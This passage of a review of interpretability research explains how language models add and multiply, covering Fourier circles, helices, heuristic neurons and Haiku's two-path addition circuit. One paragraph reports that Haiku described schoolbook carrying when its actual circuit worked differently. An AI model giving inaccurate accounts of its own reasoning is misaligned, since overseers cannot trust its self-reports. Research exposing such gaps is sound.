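The mistakes fit the proposed roles. Without long waves in the MLP layers, the model was off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but kept the right last digit. Without short waves in the attention layers, it was off by less than 6. The researchers conclude that MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention layers mainly determine remainders. But the MLP layers must also supply remainders, because removing short waves from both kinds of layer did far more damage than removing them from attention alone.

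The periodic features seem to come from pretraining, the model's initial training on general text. GPT-2-XL trained on the same additions from a random start reached only 94.44% accuracy and had no periodic peaks, and its wrong answers were off by at most 2. GPT-2-small, with 124 million parameters, reached 53.95% from a random start, but 100% in all five runs when the researchers gave it a pretrained model's token embeddings and kept them fixed. A network trained only on sums can therefore learn a worse method than one trained on general text first. But the researchers copied whole embeddings, so the result does not prove that the periodic part alone made the difference.

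GPT-J and the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 showed similar peaks without fine-tuning when the prompt contained four worked examples. The researchers could not inspect the internals of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their only evidence for those models was that every wrong answer was off by a multiple of 10. Such errors could come from getting the last digit right but the overall size wrong, but a missed carry in column addition would also produce them.

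They also fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on multiplications with products up to 10,000. It reached 74.58% accuracy, and periodic peaks appeared again. Rotation alone cannot multiply two numbers, because adding their angles gives the angle of their sum, not their product. A model could represent numbers the same way for both operations, but it would need another way to combine them for multiplication.

### The helix

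Kantamneni and Tegmark studied models without any fine-tuning and went further into how the parts fit together. On the 10,000 additions of numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. The researchers proposed that the residual stream at an operand $a$ contains

$$h_a^{l} = C\,B(a)^{\top}$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]$$

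with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The nine entries of $B(a)$ are the number itself and its coordinates on four circles. The matrix $C$, which the researchers fitted to the model's activity, places them in the stream. A single circle combined with a straight line makes a corkscrew, so they call the whole structure a generalised helix.

The researchers chose the periods 2, 5 and 10 from peaks in GPT-J's activity after its first layer. The peak at 2 disappeared when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360, but they kept that period because later interventions showed that it mattered. They added a period of 100 because its wave was strong and because people write numbers in base ten.

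To test the helix, they patched the correct first operand's helix into prompts with a wrong first operand and measured how much the logit of the correct answer rose. For comparison, they also patched in the full original activity and a summary from principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the activity varies most, regardless of what they represent. Like the helix, the PCA summary had nine dimensions. The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J.

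| Task | Full activity | PCA | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| $a$ modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| $a \div 5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition, the helix restored 86% of the effect of the full activity, clearly more than PCA did. The formula's flexibility alone is unlikely to explain this, because a helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked for the other 20%, while one fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Removing the helix directions from the stream hurt addition about as much as removing all the activity at the operand.

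The helix does worse than PCA on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and the small equation. For multiplication by 1.5, it restores only 66% of the full effect, although GPT-J gets 80% of those problems right, about the same as for addition. The model must therefore use information about the numbers that the helix leaves out, so Kantamneni and Tegmark limit their conclusion to addition.

### Four steps in GPT-J

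GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered from 0. For a prompt such as "36+59=", Kantamneni and Tegmark describe four steps:

1. The model represents 36 and 59 as helices at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix for 95, with some help from attention.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 read this helix and raise the logit of 95.

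Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads had 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them, which supports the second step. Eleven of those 20 mainly carry the operands' helices, five pass the finished sum to the output, and four do some of both. To test the third step, the researchers replaced the activity at the last position with a helix for the sum. At some layers, this nine-dimensional helix worked better than a 27-dimensional PCA summary.

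About 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to complete 80% of the prompts when the rest were fixed at their averages. The inputs to these neurons rise and fall with the same periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing the inputs with values from a formula based on the helix preserved about 75% of the performance that the real values gave. Neurons up to layer 18 respond mostly to the operands, and later ones mostly to the sum.

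Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplications that the angle-addition identities require in the third step, where the model turns the helices for 36 and 59 into the helix for 95. They call the method the Clock based on its inputs and output, but something closer to the Pizza could produce the same result. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama3.1-8B's different type of MLP lets it use other methods as well.

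They also investigated why a model would use circles when it also represents size along a line. A line fitted GPT-J's number representations almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.997), but adding positions on this line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself. Neighbouring numbers lie so close together on the line that small errors change the answer, while neighbouring digits on the circle with period 10 are 36° apart.

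### Months and weekdays in Llama

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) provides more direct evidence about Llama3.1-8B, using questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 with its ordinary base-ten circles, and later layers turn 14 into February. It does this instead of using a circle with period 12, which would be the natural tool because months repeat after 12.

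The researchers showed this by patching between tasks. When they copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model usually answered February. When they copied the sum from a month question into an addition prompt, the model answered 14. Even for month questions that the model got wrong, this second test recovered the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month.

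Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. The neurons form groups, and each group computes the sum's position on the circle for one period. They could also change the model's answer by moving the sum to another number's position on the circles. But they had to exaggerate the new positions tenfold, which suggests that later layers use other information too.

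### When a periodic code is usable

Researchers often detect Fourier features by looking for peaks in a spectrum, but these peaks are weak evidence that a model uses the features to add. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include everyone behind the GPT-2-XL study, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model it examined and in older word embeddings. The peaks appear even where there is no method of addition, in a simple count of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a body of text, presumably because people favour round numbers.

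A stricter test is whether a linear probe can read a number's remainder from its embedding. Fu and colleagues trained several networks on the same 10 billion tokens of text and scored the probes from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect). For remainders modulo 10, a transformer scored 85 and Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design, scored 78. The LSTM, an older recurrent design, did no better than guessing, even though its period-10 wave was stronger than the transformer's.

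They proved that the wave can be arbitrarily strong while a linear probe does hardly better than chance. Their construction gives each number a position on a line,

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod T) + B\,\lfloor n/T \rfloor$$

where $A$ sets the strength of the wave and $B$ the distance between successive blocks of $T$ numbers. Take $T$ = 10 and $A$ = 1. If $B$ is tiny, all numbers ending in 3 lie close to position 3, and a probe can easily pick them out. If $B$ is 20, then 3 lies at 3, 13 at 23 and 43 at 83, with numbers of every other ending in between. A linear classifier with ten classes can cut the line into at most ten stretches, so for the numbers from 0 to 999 it gets at most 10.9% right. The wave with period 10 has the same strength in both cases.

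Whether a network learns the usable version depends on its training data, its architecture and its optimiser, the procedure that adjusts its weights. When the researchers replaced the numbers in the training text with numbers from other documents, the transformer's score fell from 85 to 29, and when they drew each number at random according to its overall frequency, it fell to chance. The peaks remained after both changes. Giving the LSTM a residual stream like a transformer's raised its score to 39. The transformer scored 85 with the Muon optimiser and 72 with the more common AdamW, but Mamba-2, which is recurrent like the LSTM, did slightly better with AdamW.

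The tokeniser mattered most clearly when the researchers trained transformers on nothing but addition. With operands of up to nine digits in groups of three, the networks developed nearly perfect codes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. With operands below 1,000, each a single token, the probes stayed near chance, and the representation changed with the optimiser and the random starting point. The reason is that splitting a number into groups makes ordinary addition modular. Each group of the answer is

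$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the carry from the group to its right. A sum that fits in one token never wraps around, so nothing pushes the network towards remainders. This agrees with the earlier finding that GPT-2-XL developed no periodic peaks when it learned single-token sums from a random start.

The periods also follow the way people write numbers. Training on base-15 addition produced codes for remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15.

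None of this overturns the work on pretrained models. Fu and colleagues probed eight of them, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and found that all encoded remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 nearly perfectly. The studies of GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and Llama also used ablation or patching, which provide evidence that Fourier peaks alone cannot.

### How large the numbers were

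The interventions on language models all involved small numbers. Operands went up to 99 for the helix, 100 for the addition task in Feucht and colleagues' work, and 260 for GPT-2-XL. The models produced each answer as a single token in one forward pass. In GPT-J, the linear part of the number representation breaks at 100, and Kantamneni and Tegmark used only two-digit operands because the model seems to represent three-digit numbers in a different space.

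Circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 all repeat after 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on each. When Feucht and colleagues copied the sum 14 from a month question into an addition prompt, the probability of 114 rose along with that of 14, and 114 was sometimes the more probable of the two. To tell them apart, a model needs a representation of size or a circle with a longer period. In GPT-J, many neurons promote answers in a pattern with period 200, which Kantamneni and Tegmark think may separate sums below 100 from larger ones.

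In principle, the code can extend to larger numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal digits are themselves a kind of helix, with periods of 10, 100 and so on. Once a model has the last digit, the remaining candidates on the circle with period 100 are 36° apart, so that circle needs no more precision than the one with period 10. But each extra digit needs another circle, so a network with a fixed set of circles can only add numbers up to a certain size. Such a network can add pairs it has never seen, which a lookup table cannot do, but it does not implement a general algorithm.

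Longer numbers take up several tokens, so the model also needs carries. A sum's remainder doesn't show whether there was a carry, since 50 + 50 and 700 + 400 both leave 100 modulo 1000, but only the second carries into the next group of digits. Fu and colleagues' networks learned nine-digit addition almost perfectly, so a transformer can solve this problem, but the researchers examined the number embeddings and did not trace how carries pass from one group of digits to the next. They also used probes to read remainders modulo 100 and 1000 from Llama-3-8B for numbers up to 999,999, but did not test whether the model uses these remainders to add.

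*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the circuit in Llama3.1-8B as a truly general and reliable algorithm, and argues that it gives us reason to trust the model on various kinds of additions it hasn't seen. The patching shows that one mechanism handles plain sums, months, weekdays and hours, but not whether that mechanism, or any extension of it, can add two twelve-digit numbers.

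## Do the accounts describe one method or several?

The heuristic neurons and the Fourier circles come from similar models doing similar sums, so they may be two descriptions of one calculation. Anthropic researchers added a third description in 2025, when they traced how the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

### Two paths to 95

Single neurons are often hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate Haiku's MLP layers, with an error of about 22%. This network uses 30 million features, about 235 of which are active on an average token. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", they diagrammed which active features strengthened or weakened which others, then checked the diagram by changing features in the model.

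One path in the diagram estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding a number near 57 feeds one for adding numbers near 36 and 60, which feeds one for sums near 92. Another path finds the last digit. Features for operands ending in 6 and 9 activate a lookup feature, which responds to a particular pair of inputs and supplies a stored result, much as people remember that 6 + 9 = 15. This one promotes sums ending in 5. A third path estimates the size with moderate precision. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers, where the paths combine to give 95.

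There is a mathematical reason for the lookup step. Suppose a neuron adds up one contribution from each operand and fires when the total, $p(a,b)$, is above zero. Then

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same contributions. If the neuron fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the neuron must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. No neuron of this kind can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. But neurons in one layer can detect particular pairs, and a later layer can collect all the pairs that make 5. Neurons in the Llama 3 models multiply two totals together, so this restriction does not apply to them in the same form.

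To test the diagram, the researchers inverted groups of features, setting them to the negative of their normal values. Inverting the features for an operand ending in 6 suppressed the whole last-digit path but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. Inverting the features for the operands' rough size suppressed the estimate and left the last-digit path intact. The two paths are therefore largely separate. The wrong answers are harder to explain. An answer of 98 looks as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit, but inverting the features for the operand ending in 9 produced 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

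When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding 3, 5 and 1. But the diagram for that conversation contained the same features as before. According to the researchers, a model learns to describe arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do arithmetic by a separate process. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence about the circuit.

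### When an estimate and a last digit are enough

Like GPT-2-XL, Haiku combines a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit. If the estimate limits the sum to the numbers from 88 to 97 and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95. This method always works if the last digit is right, the estimated range contains the true sum, and the range covers at most ten consecutive whole numbers. A range that small can't contain two numbers with the same last digit, because they would be at least 10 apart.

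The method can give a wrong answer if any of these conditions fails. A window from 85 to 97 is too wide, because it leaves both 85 and 95 as possible answers. A window from 78 to 87 is narrow enough but misses the true sum, so the method gives 85. If the window were right but the last digit were wrongly computed as 4, the answer would be 94.

The width of the window depends on how precisely the model represents the operands. If it narrows one operand to $p$ consecutive numbers and the other to $q$, the sum can take $p + q - 1$ values, so the method needs $p + q \le 11$. Narrowing each operand to five numbers is enough. Knowing only the tens digits is too imprecise, because a number in the thirties plus one in the fifties can be anything from 80 to 98, which again leaves both 85 and 95 possible. Column addition uses the carry to decide between them, while Haiku needs an estimate precise enough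 to exclude 85.

Haiku answered 98 after the intervention, which suggests that its estimate does not have sharp cutoffs. If the estimate had strictly limited the answer to between 88 and 97, a last digit of 8 would have produced 88. Haiku also has features for sums that begin with 9, and such features may have kept the tens digit at 9.

### One addition mechanism, many uses

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is active in many texts that do not look like arithmetic. In one table of astronomical measurements, it is active where an observation that began at minute 6 should end about 39 minutes later, at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps predict the publication year, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995 because the first volume appeared in 1960. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

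The result of an addition can also serve as an intermediate step. For "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 push Haiku towards answering 9. They also feed features that use the 9 in the multiplication when the prompt shows that there is more to calculate. Haiku correctly answers 27.

Feucht and colleagues found similar reuse in Llama3.1-8B, which uses its ordinary base-ten addition to answer questions about months, weekdays and hours. In layer 18, they looked for neurons whose output lies largely in the directions that hold the answer, and found 28 for plain addition, 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of the neurons for months, weekdays and hours were among the 28 for plain addition. Setting those 28 to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and removing every other MLP neuron in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

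Llama3.1-8B represents the days of the week in a circle, but the circle appears reliably at the end of the prompt only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has done the addition. Most of its errors on these questions occur when the answer has to pass the end of the cycle, as in "two months after December". These errors fit a method that adds first and converts the result afterwards.

Reuse is evidence that these models do not store separate answers for each kind of text. Naganna and colleagues' finding that sums, word problems and code share neurons also supports this. But a reused mechanism is not necessarily a general algorithm, since a memorised table entry for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is useful wherever those endings occur.

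### Are heuristic neurons parts of a Fourier computation?

On one reading, a heuristic neuron is one small part of a Fourier computation, viewed on its own. The 28 neurons in Llama3.1-8B are the best evidence for this. For questions about hours, one of them combines two signals. The first responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, such as 15:00, and the second responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5, such as 6 or 11. Such a neuron would probably count as a modulo heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' catalogue.

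However, this neuron belongs to the group for the circle with period 5. Each neuron in the group adds an arrow to the circle, and the arrow's length depends on how active the neuron is. Together, the arrows point to the sum's remainder after division by 5. When Feucht and colleagues removed only the two neurons with period 2, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

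Range heuristics could have a similar origin. A wave with a period of 100 or 200 is high over a long run of neighbouring sums and low elsewhere, so a neuron whose activation follows it would look like a range detector. This fits Kantamneni and Tegmark's success in replacing the inputs of GPT-J's neurons with values from a periodic formula.

Nikankin and colleagues consider Fourier features only a partial view because many other kinds of rule are involved. They list neurons for multiples of 13, which is not a period in the Fourier studies, for equal operands, and for a few unrelated division results.

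These examples matter because any pattern over a finite set of numbers is a sum of waves, given enough of them, so a Fourier description explains something only if a few periods are enough. A neuron that fires when the operands are equal responds only to a difference of 0, and reproducing that spike takes many periods. The Anthropic researchers likewise found that Haiku's features for sums beginning with 9 or 95 did not fit a Fourier description, although they considered their results broadly consistent with both the heuristic and the Fourier accounts.

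For addition, the two readings are probably compatible. The clearest exceptions come from subtraction, multiplication and division, and the helix also worked less well for the last two than for addition. But Feucht and colleagues examined the neurons of one layer, while the bag of heuristics covers 16 layers. Some neurons in the later layers may convert a finished sum into an output token, as the last layers of GPT-J do. A direct test would measure how well a formula with a few periods predicts the activity of each addition neuron in the bag.

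### Circuits for single digits

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) divided the calculation by digit position. They looked for neurons in Llama3-8B whose activity distinguishes the small sums within one column, such as 7 + 1 in the ones column of 347 + 231. On average, about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of the three digit-position circuits. That is far more than the 1.5% in the bag of heuristics, because Baeumel and colleagues selected neurons for what they respond to, not for how much they affect the answer.

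They then patched one circuit at a time. Since 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773, copying the activity of the ones circuit from the second prompt into the first should give 573. The table shows how often such a patch changed the model's answer exactly as intended in problems where the second operand differed.

| Model | Ones | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
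| Llama3-70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These rates are well above what we would expect if every neuron handled the whole number, since the unpatched model almost never gives such mixed answers. But they come from the selection threshold that worked best for each circuit, and many patches still failed. The separation is also incomplete. Patching the ones circuit in Llama3-8B raised the probability of the intended answer by 31 percentage points, but it also added 11 points to the probability of an answer in which both the ones and tens digits changed.

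None of these problems involved a carry, so each digit of the answer depended on only one digit of each operand. In a further test, Baeumel and colleagues patched the ones circuit with activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. If the patch had transferred the carry as well as the new ones digit, the answer would have changed from 578 to 582. But the probability of 572, which has the new ones digit and no carry, rose much more than that of 582. The researchers conclude that separate components probably handle carries. Alternatively, the neurons for the tens digit may work out the carry themselves. The patch would then not have added a carry, because those neurons still received the original 7 and 1.

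The researchers also inspected the 20 most selective neurons of each circuit in layers 15 to 24 and found rules like those in the bag of heuristics. A neuron for even results belonged to the ones circuit, and one for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds circuit. They suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of digit circuits, although they describe this evidence as preliminary. This could plausibly explain rules about parity or a whole block of hundreds, but not a neuron for multiples of 13, because divisibility by 13 depends on all the digits together. Du and colleagues could link only about a fifth of the most important addition neurons in Llama3-8B to a single digit of the result, which also counts against a neat division by digit.

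Gemma 2 9B writes one digit per token. When the researchers measured it just before it wrote the hundreds digit, they found a large circuit for that digit, a tens circuit that mostly disappeared after a few layers, and no ones circuit. The method therefore depends partly on how a model splits numbers into tokens, even if the models share some components.

### What becomes readable, layer by layer

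If a model uses column addition, carries should appear inside it before the digits that depend on them. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained probes on every layer of an instruction-tuned version of Llama3-8B. The probes could detect the form of the expression, such as $a + b$ or $a + a$, by about layer 14. By layer 19, they could detect carries almost perfectly, along with the sum. Probes for the separate digits of the result became highly accurate only in the last few layers. The right answer first became the top candidate between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30.

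The probes do not show that the model adds column by column, although this order looks like a calculation in stages. Each probe for the sum distinguished only ten neighbouring results, such as 500 to 509, so it needed little more than the last digit. A probe can also detect a carry even if the model never computes it as a separate quantity. A lookup feature for endings 6 and 9 is active only when the ones produce a carry, so a probe could detect carries from a set of such features. Yan argues that the results favour computation over memory but does not claim that the model follows a human algorithm. The bag of heuristics is also a form of computation, so the probes do not help to choose between the accounts.

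### Heuristic or algorithm?

Much of the dispute depends on the meaning of "algorithm", as the two accounts of GPT-J show. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J adds with the Clock, which they call an algorithm, meaning a definite sequence of mathematical operations. They allow that the model may combine it with other methods. Nikankin and colleagues include GPT-J among the models that use no robust algorithm, by which they mean a procedure that keeps working on new problems, and they cite the model's mistakes as evidence against one.

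A mechanism can be an algorithm in the first sense without being one in the second. Haiku's estimate and its last digit are both heuristics, because each leaves several candidates. Together they form an exact procedure whenever the window is narrow enough and both parts are right. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that compact, principled circuits exist alongside cruder mechanisms in the same model. They propose asking which mechanisms handle a particular task instead of assigning all language models to one level. For arithmetic, this means specifying the range of problems over which a mechanism is a "heuristic" or an "algorithm".

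Experiments can then test that range. Unseen pairs of operands do little to distinguish the methods, since lookup features, Fourier circles and column addition can all handle them. Sums of two numbers below 100 are an especially weak test because there are only 10,000 of them, and a large training corpus could include many.

Carries separate the accounts better. In their earlier work on lookahead, Baeumel and colleagues proposed that models writing one digit at a time look only one column ahead. If the tens digits add up to $t$, such a model chooses the carry into the hundreds from

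$$\left\{\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor \frac{t+1}{10} \right\rfloor\right\}$$

because it does not know whether the ones will add another 1. The two values are the same unless $t = 9$, in which case the model has to guess. A model that follows the whole chain of carries should do no worse when $t = 9$. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B did do worse. They had trouble with the first digit in sums such as 246 + 155 = 401, where a carry passes through the tens, and 256 + 142 = 398, where there is no carry but the tens still add up to 9. On the other types of carry, they chose the first digit reliably.

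The location of these errors is good evidence for a short lookahead, but the overall accuracy is less convincing. Baeumel and colleagues predicted that a one-column lookahead would get 97.4% of first digits right, close to the 97.1% they measured for Gemma and the 94.6% for Mistral when the prompt contained no worked example. However, their calculation treats the 19 possible values of $t$ as equally likely. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9, so a model that guessed in those cases would get about 95% of first digits right. Gemma's higher score suggests that it sometimes has information about the ones column when it writes the first digit.

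Longer operands are a harder test for a method like Haiku's. For two numbers below 100, a window of ten covers about a twentieth of the possible sums. For two numbers below a million, it covers one in 200,000. Relying only on an estimate and a last digit would no longer be realistic, and the model would need to determine more digits separately and handle the carries between them.

A model could add numbers with one mechanism that it applies to every column, as people do with a single addition table, or with a separate set of rules for each position. Only the single mechanism would extend to lengths the model had not learned. Within a single three-digit token, the evidence favours separate sets, since Baeumel and colleagues found mostly different neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds. But Llama 3 writes a longer answer in several forward passes, and it could reuse the same three sets for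 each group of digits. Researchers could test this by patching these neurons while the model adds six-digit numbers and checking whether the same ones control the corresponding digits in both halves of the answer.

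## Why is multiplication hard to learn?

Each column of an addition involves only one digit of each operand, but a digit of a product may depend on every digit of both. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) write the schoolbook method as a rule for each column. They number the digits from the right, so $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the operands' ones digits.

$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j \qquad \hat c_k = s_k + r_{k-1} \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10 \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat c_k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

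Here $s_k$ is the sum of the partial products in column $k$, and $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the column to its right (0 for the ones column). They add up to the running sum $\hat c_k$. Its last digit, $c_k$, goes into the answer, and the remaining digits form the next carry, $r_k$.

For 12 × 34, the ones column contains 2 × 4 = 8, so one writes 8 and carries nothing. The tens column contains 2 × 3 and 1 × 4, which add up to 10, so one writes 0 and carries 1. The hundreds column contains 1 × 3 = 3, and the carry makes it 4. The product is 408.

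### The middle digits

The columns become very unequal as the numbers get longer. The table shows the rule applied to 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, an example from the training data of Bai and colleagues.

| Column | Partial products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1×5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Tens | 1×1 + 3×5 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| Thousands | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
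| Ten thousands | 3×5 + 3×0 + 8×1 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| Hundred thousands | 3×5 + 8×0 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| Millions | 8×5 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| Ten millions | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The thousands column uses all eight operand digits directly. Columns further left also depend on all of them, but the digits on the far right affect those columns only through carries, and each carry passes on about a tenth of a running sum. The first digit of the product is therefore fairly easy to estimate; in this example, 8 × 5 = 40 already gives the 4. The middle digits can't be estimated this way, because a small change in almost any operand digit changes them.

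*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each flip an output bit if changed alone. In binary multiplication, the middle bits of the product are especially sensitive, and their sensitivity grows in proportion to the length of the numbers, far faster than in addition. When the researchers trained a small transformer to multiply 12-digit binary numbers directly, it got the digits at both ends of the product right but did much worse in the middle.

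### One network, two kinds of training

Bai and colleagues looked for the smallest case in which one training method fails and another works. They settled on multiplying four-digit numbers with a two-layer transformer that has four attention heads per layer, trained from scratch on 80,800 products. These cover about 0.1% of the possible pairs, so memorizing whole products would not help much with new ones. They wrote all numbers with the ones digit first, so that the model produced its answer in the same direction as the carries.

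Standard training gave a small network only the operands and the answer. The network got about 1% of products right, and neither training for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 nor using a larger network with 12 layers and eight heads made a difference. The small network got about 81% of individual digits right, so a typical answer had one or two wrong digits out of eight.

The same two-layer network reached 100% accuracy on 1,000 unseen products when trained with implicit chain of thought. In this method, a model first learns to write out its steps, and training then removes them. The earliest version, in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained a separate network to predict the internal activity of a teacher model that wrote out its steps. One motive was to generate fewer tokens, since a five-digit product took about seventy intermediate tokens.

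*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) replaced this with a simpler procedure, which Bai and colleagues adopted. For 12 × 34, the model first learns to write the two rows, 48 and 360, before the answer. With the digits reversed, it writes "84 + 063" and then "804". Training then drops the first 8, so the model has to go from the question straight to "4 + 063". Next it drops the 4, and so on. After six removals, no steps remain and the model goes directly from the question to "804".

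The working has to be removed gradually. Deng and colleagues removed eight tokens per pass through the data, and training failed when they removed sixteen. Training also worked much worse when they removed tokens from the end of the working instead of the beginning. They had to reset the optimiser after each removal because its running estimates no longer fitted the changed task. Even then, one of two runs on nine-digit numbers failed, although the runs differed only in their random seed.

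Training with the vanishing steps improved accuracy greatly when it worked. The table shows how accurately GPT-2 Small, a pretrained model with 12 layers, gave direct answers after training with and without those steps.

| Digits in each operand | Question and answer only | Implicit chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 0% | 99% |

### Storing and retrieving partial products

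To find what the failed network lacked, Bai and colleagues changed one operand digit at a time and measured how the logits of each product digit shifted. In the successful network, the product digits responded to the operand digits that the column rule requires, while in the failed one some of these responses were missing for the middle digits. A probe for the running sum was also much more accurate on the successful network.

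That network collects partial products in two stages. In layer 1, each head attends to a pair of digits, one from each operand, and adds information about the pair to the residual stream at the current position. In layer 2, when the model is about to write an answer digit, the heads attend to the earlier positions that hold the pairs needed for that digit.

For the hundreds digit, $c_2$, the model needs the pairs $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$, plus the carry from the tens. It stores $a_2b_0$ at the position of $b_0$, and $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$ at the position of $b_2$. At the position of the answer's ones digit, $c_0$, it stores $a_1b_0$ and $a_0b_1$, which determine most of the carry. The researchers call this structure an attention tree, because the links branch from the answer digit to the stored pairs and from there to the operands. They are less sure how the model includes $a_0b_0$,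 but that pair has little effect on this digit.

A head that divides its attention between two digits outputs a weighted sum of two vectors, roughly

$$\alpha A_i + (1-\alpha) B_j$$

where $A_i$ and $B_j$ stand for the two digits and $\alpha$ is the share of attention on the first. Plotted in three dimensions, these outputs can form clusters for the values of one digit, each containing a smaller copy of the same arrangement for the other digit. The position of a point therefore identifies the pair, but adding two vectors does not multiply the digits. A later step must still get from 7 and 8 to 56. Bai and colleagues do not trace that step, which could be something like a times table, since there are only 100 pairs.

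The successful network also represents single digits with Fourier features, much as language models do for addition. Six terms describe each digit: a constant, two coordinates on a circle with period 10, two on a circle with period 5, and one value for whether it is odd or even. In a three-dimensional plot of the last layer, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits form another parallel to it, with 0 opposite 5 and 2 opposite 7. The failed network has no obvious pattern.

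The six terms fit the last layer's activity with a median $R^2$ of 0.99, compared with 0.84 for the digit embeddings. Fitting six terms to random values for ten digits would give an $R^2$ of about 0.56 on average, so the evidence is much stronger for the last layer.

The evidence for this circuit comes mostly from attention patterns, probes and changes to the input. The researchers did not patch the stored pairs to check whether the answer changes accordingly, although others had done this kind of test on the addition circuits. The mechanism also seems tied to four-digit operands, because the heads attend to particular positions. It is much more orderly than a bag of heuristics, but nothing suggests that it would work on longer numbers.

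### A hint about the running sum

The order in which the networks learned the digits is further evidence of what goes wrong. Under standard training, they first learned the two lowest digits of the product and the highest, then the hundreds digit. They never learned the four digits from the thousands to the millions. Those digits were the only remaining source of error, so training could reduce the error only by improving them, yet their error stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network had reached a local optimum, where no small adjustment helps even though a much better solution exists.

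They tested this diagnosis by training the network to track the running sum. They attached a small linear readout to each of two heads in layer 2 and added its error to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2} \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z_k^h - \hat c_k\right)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, $z_k^h$ is the running sum that the readout on head $h$ predicts for column $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra term.

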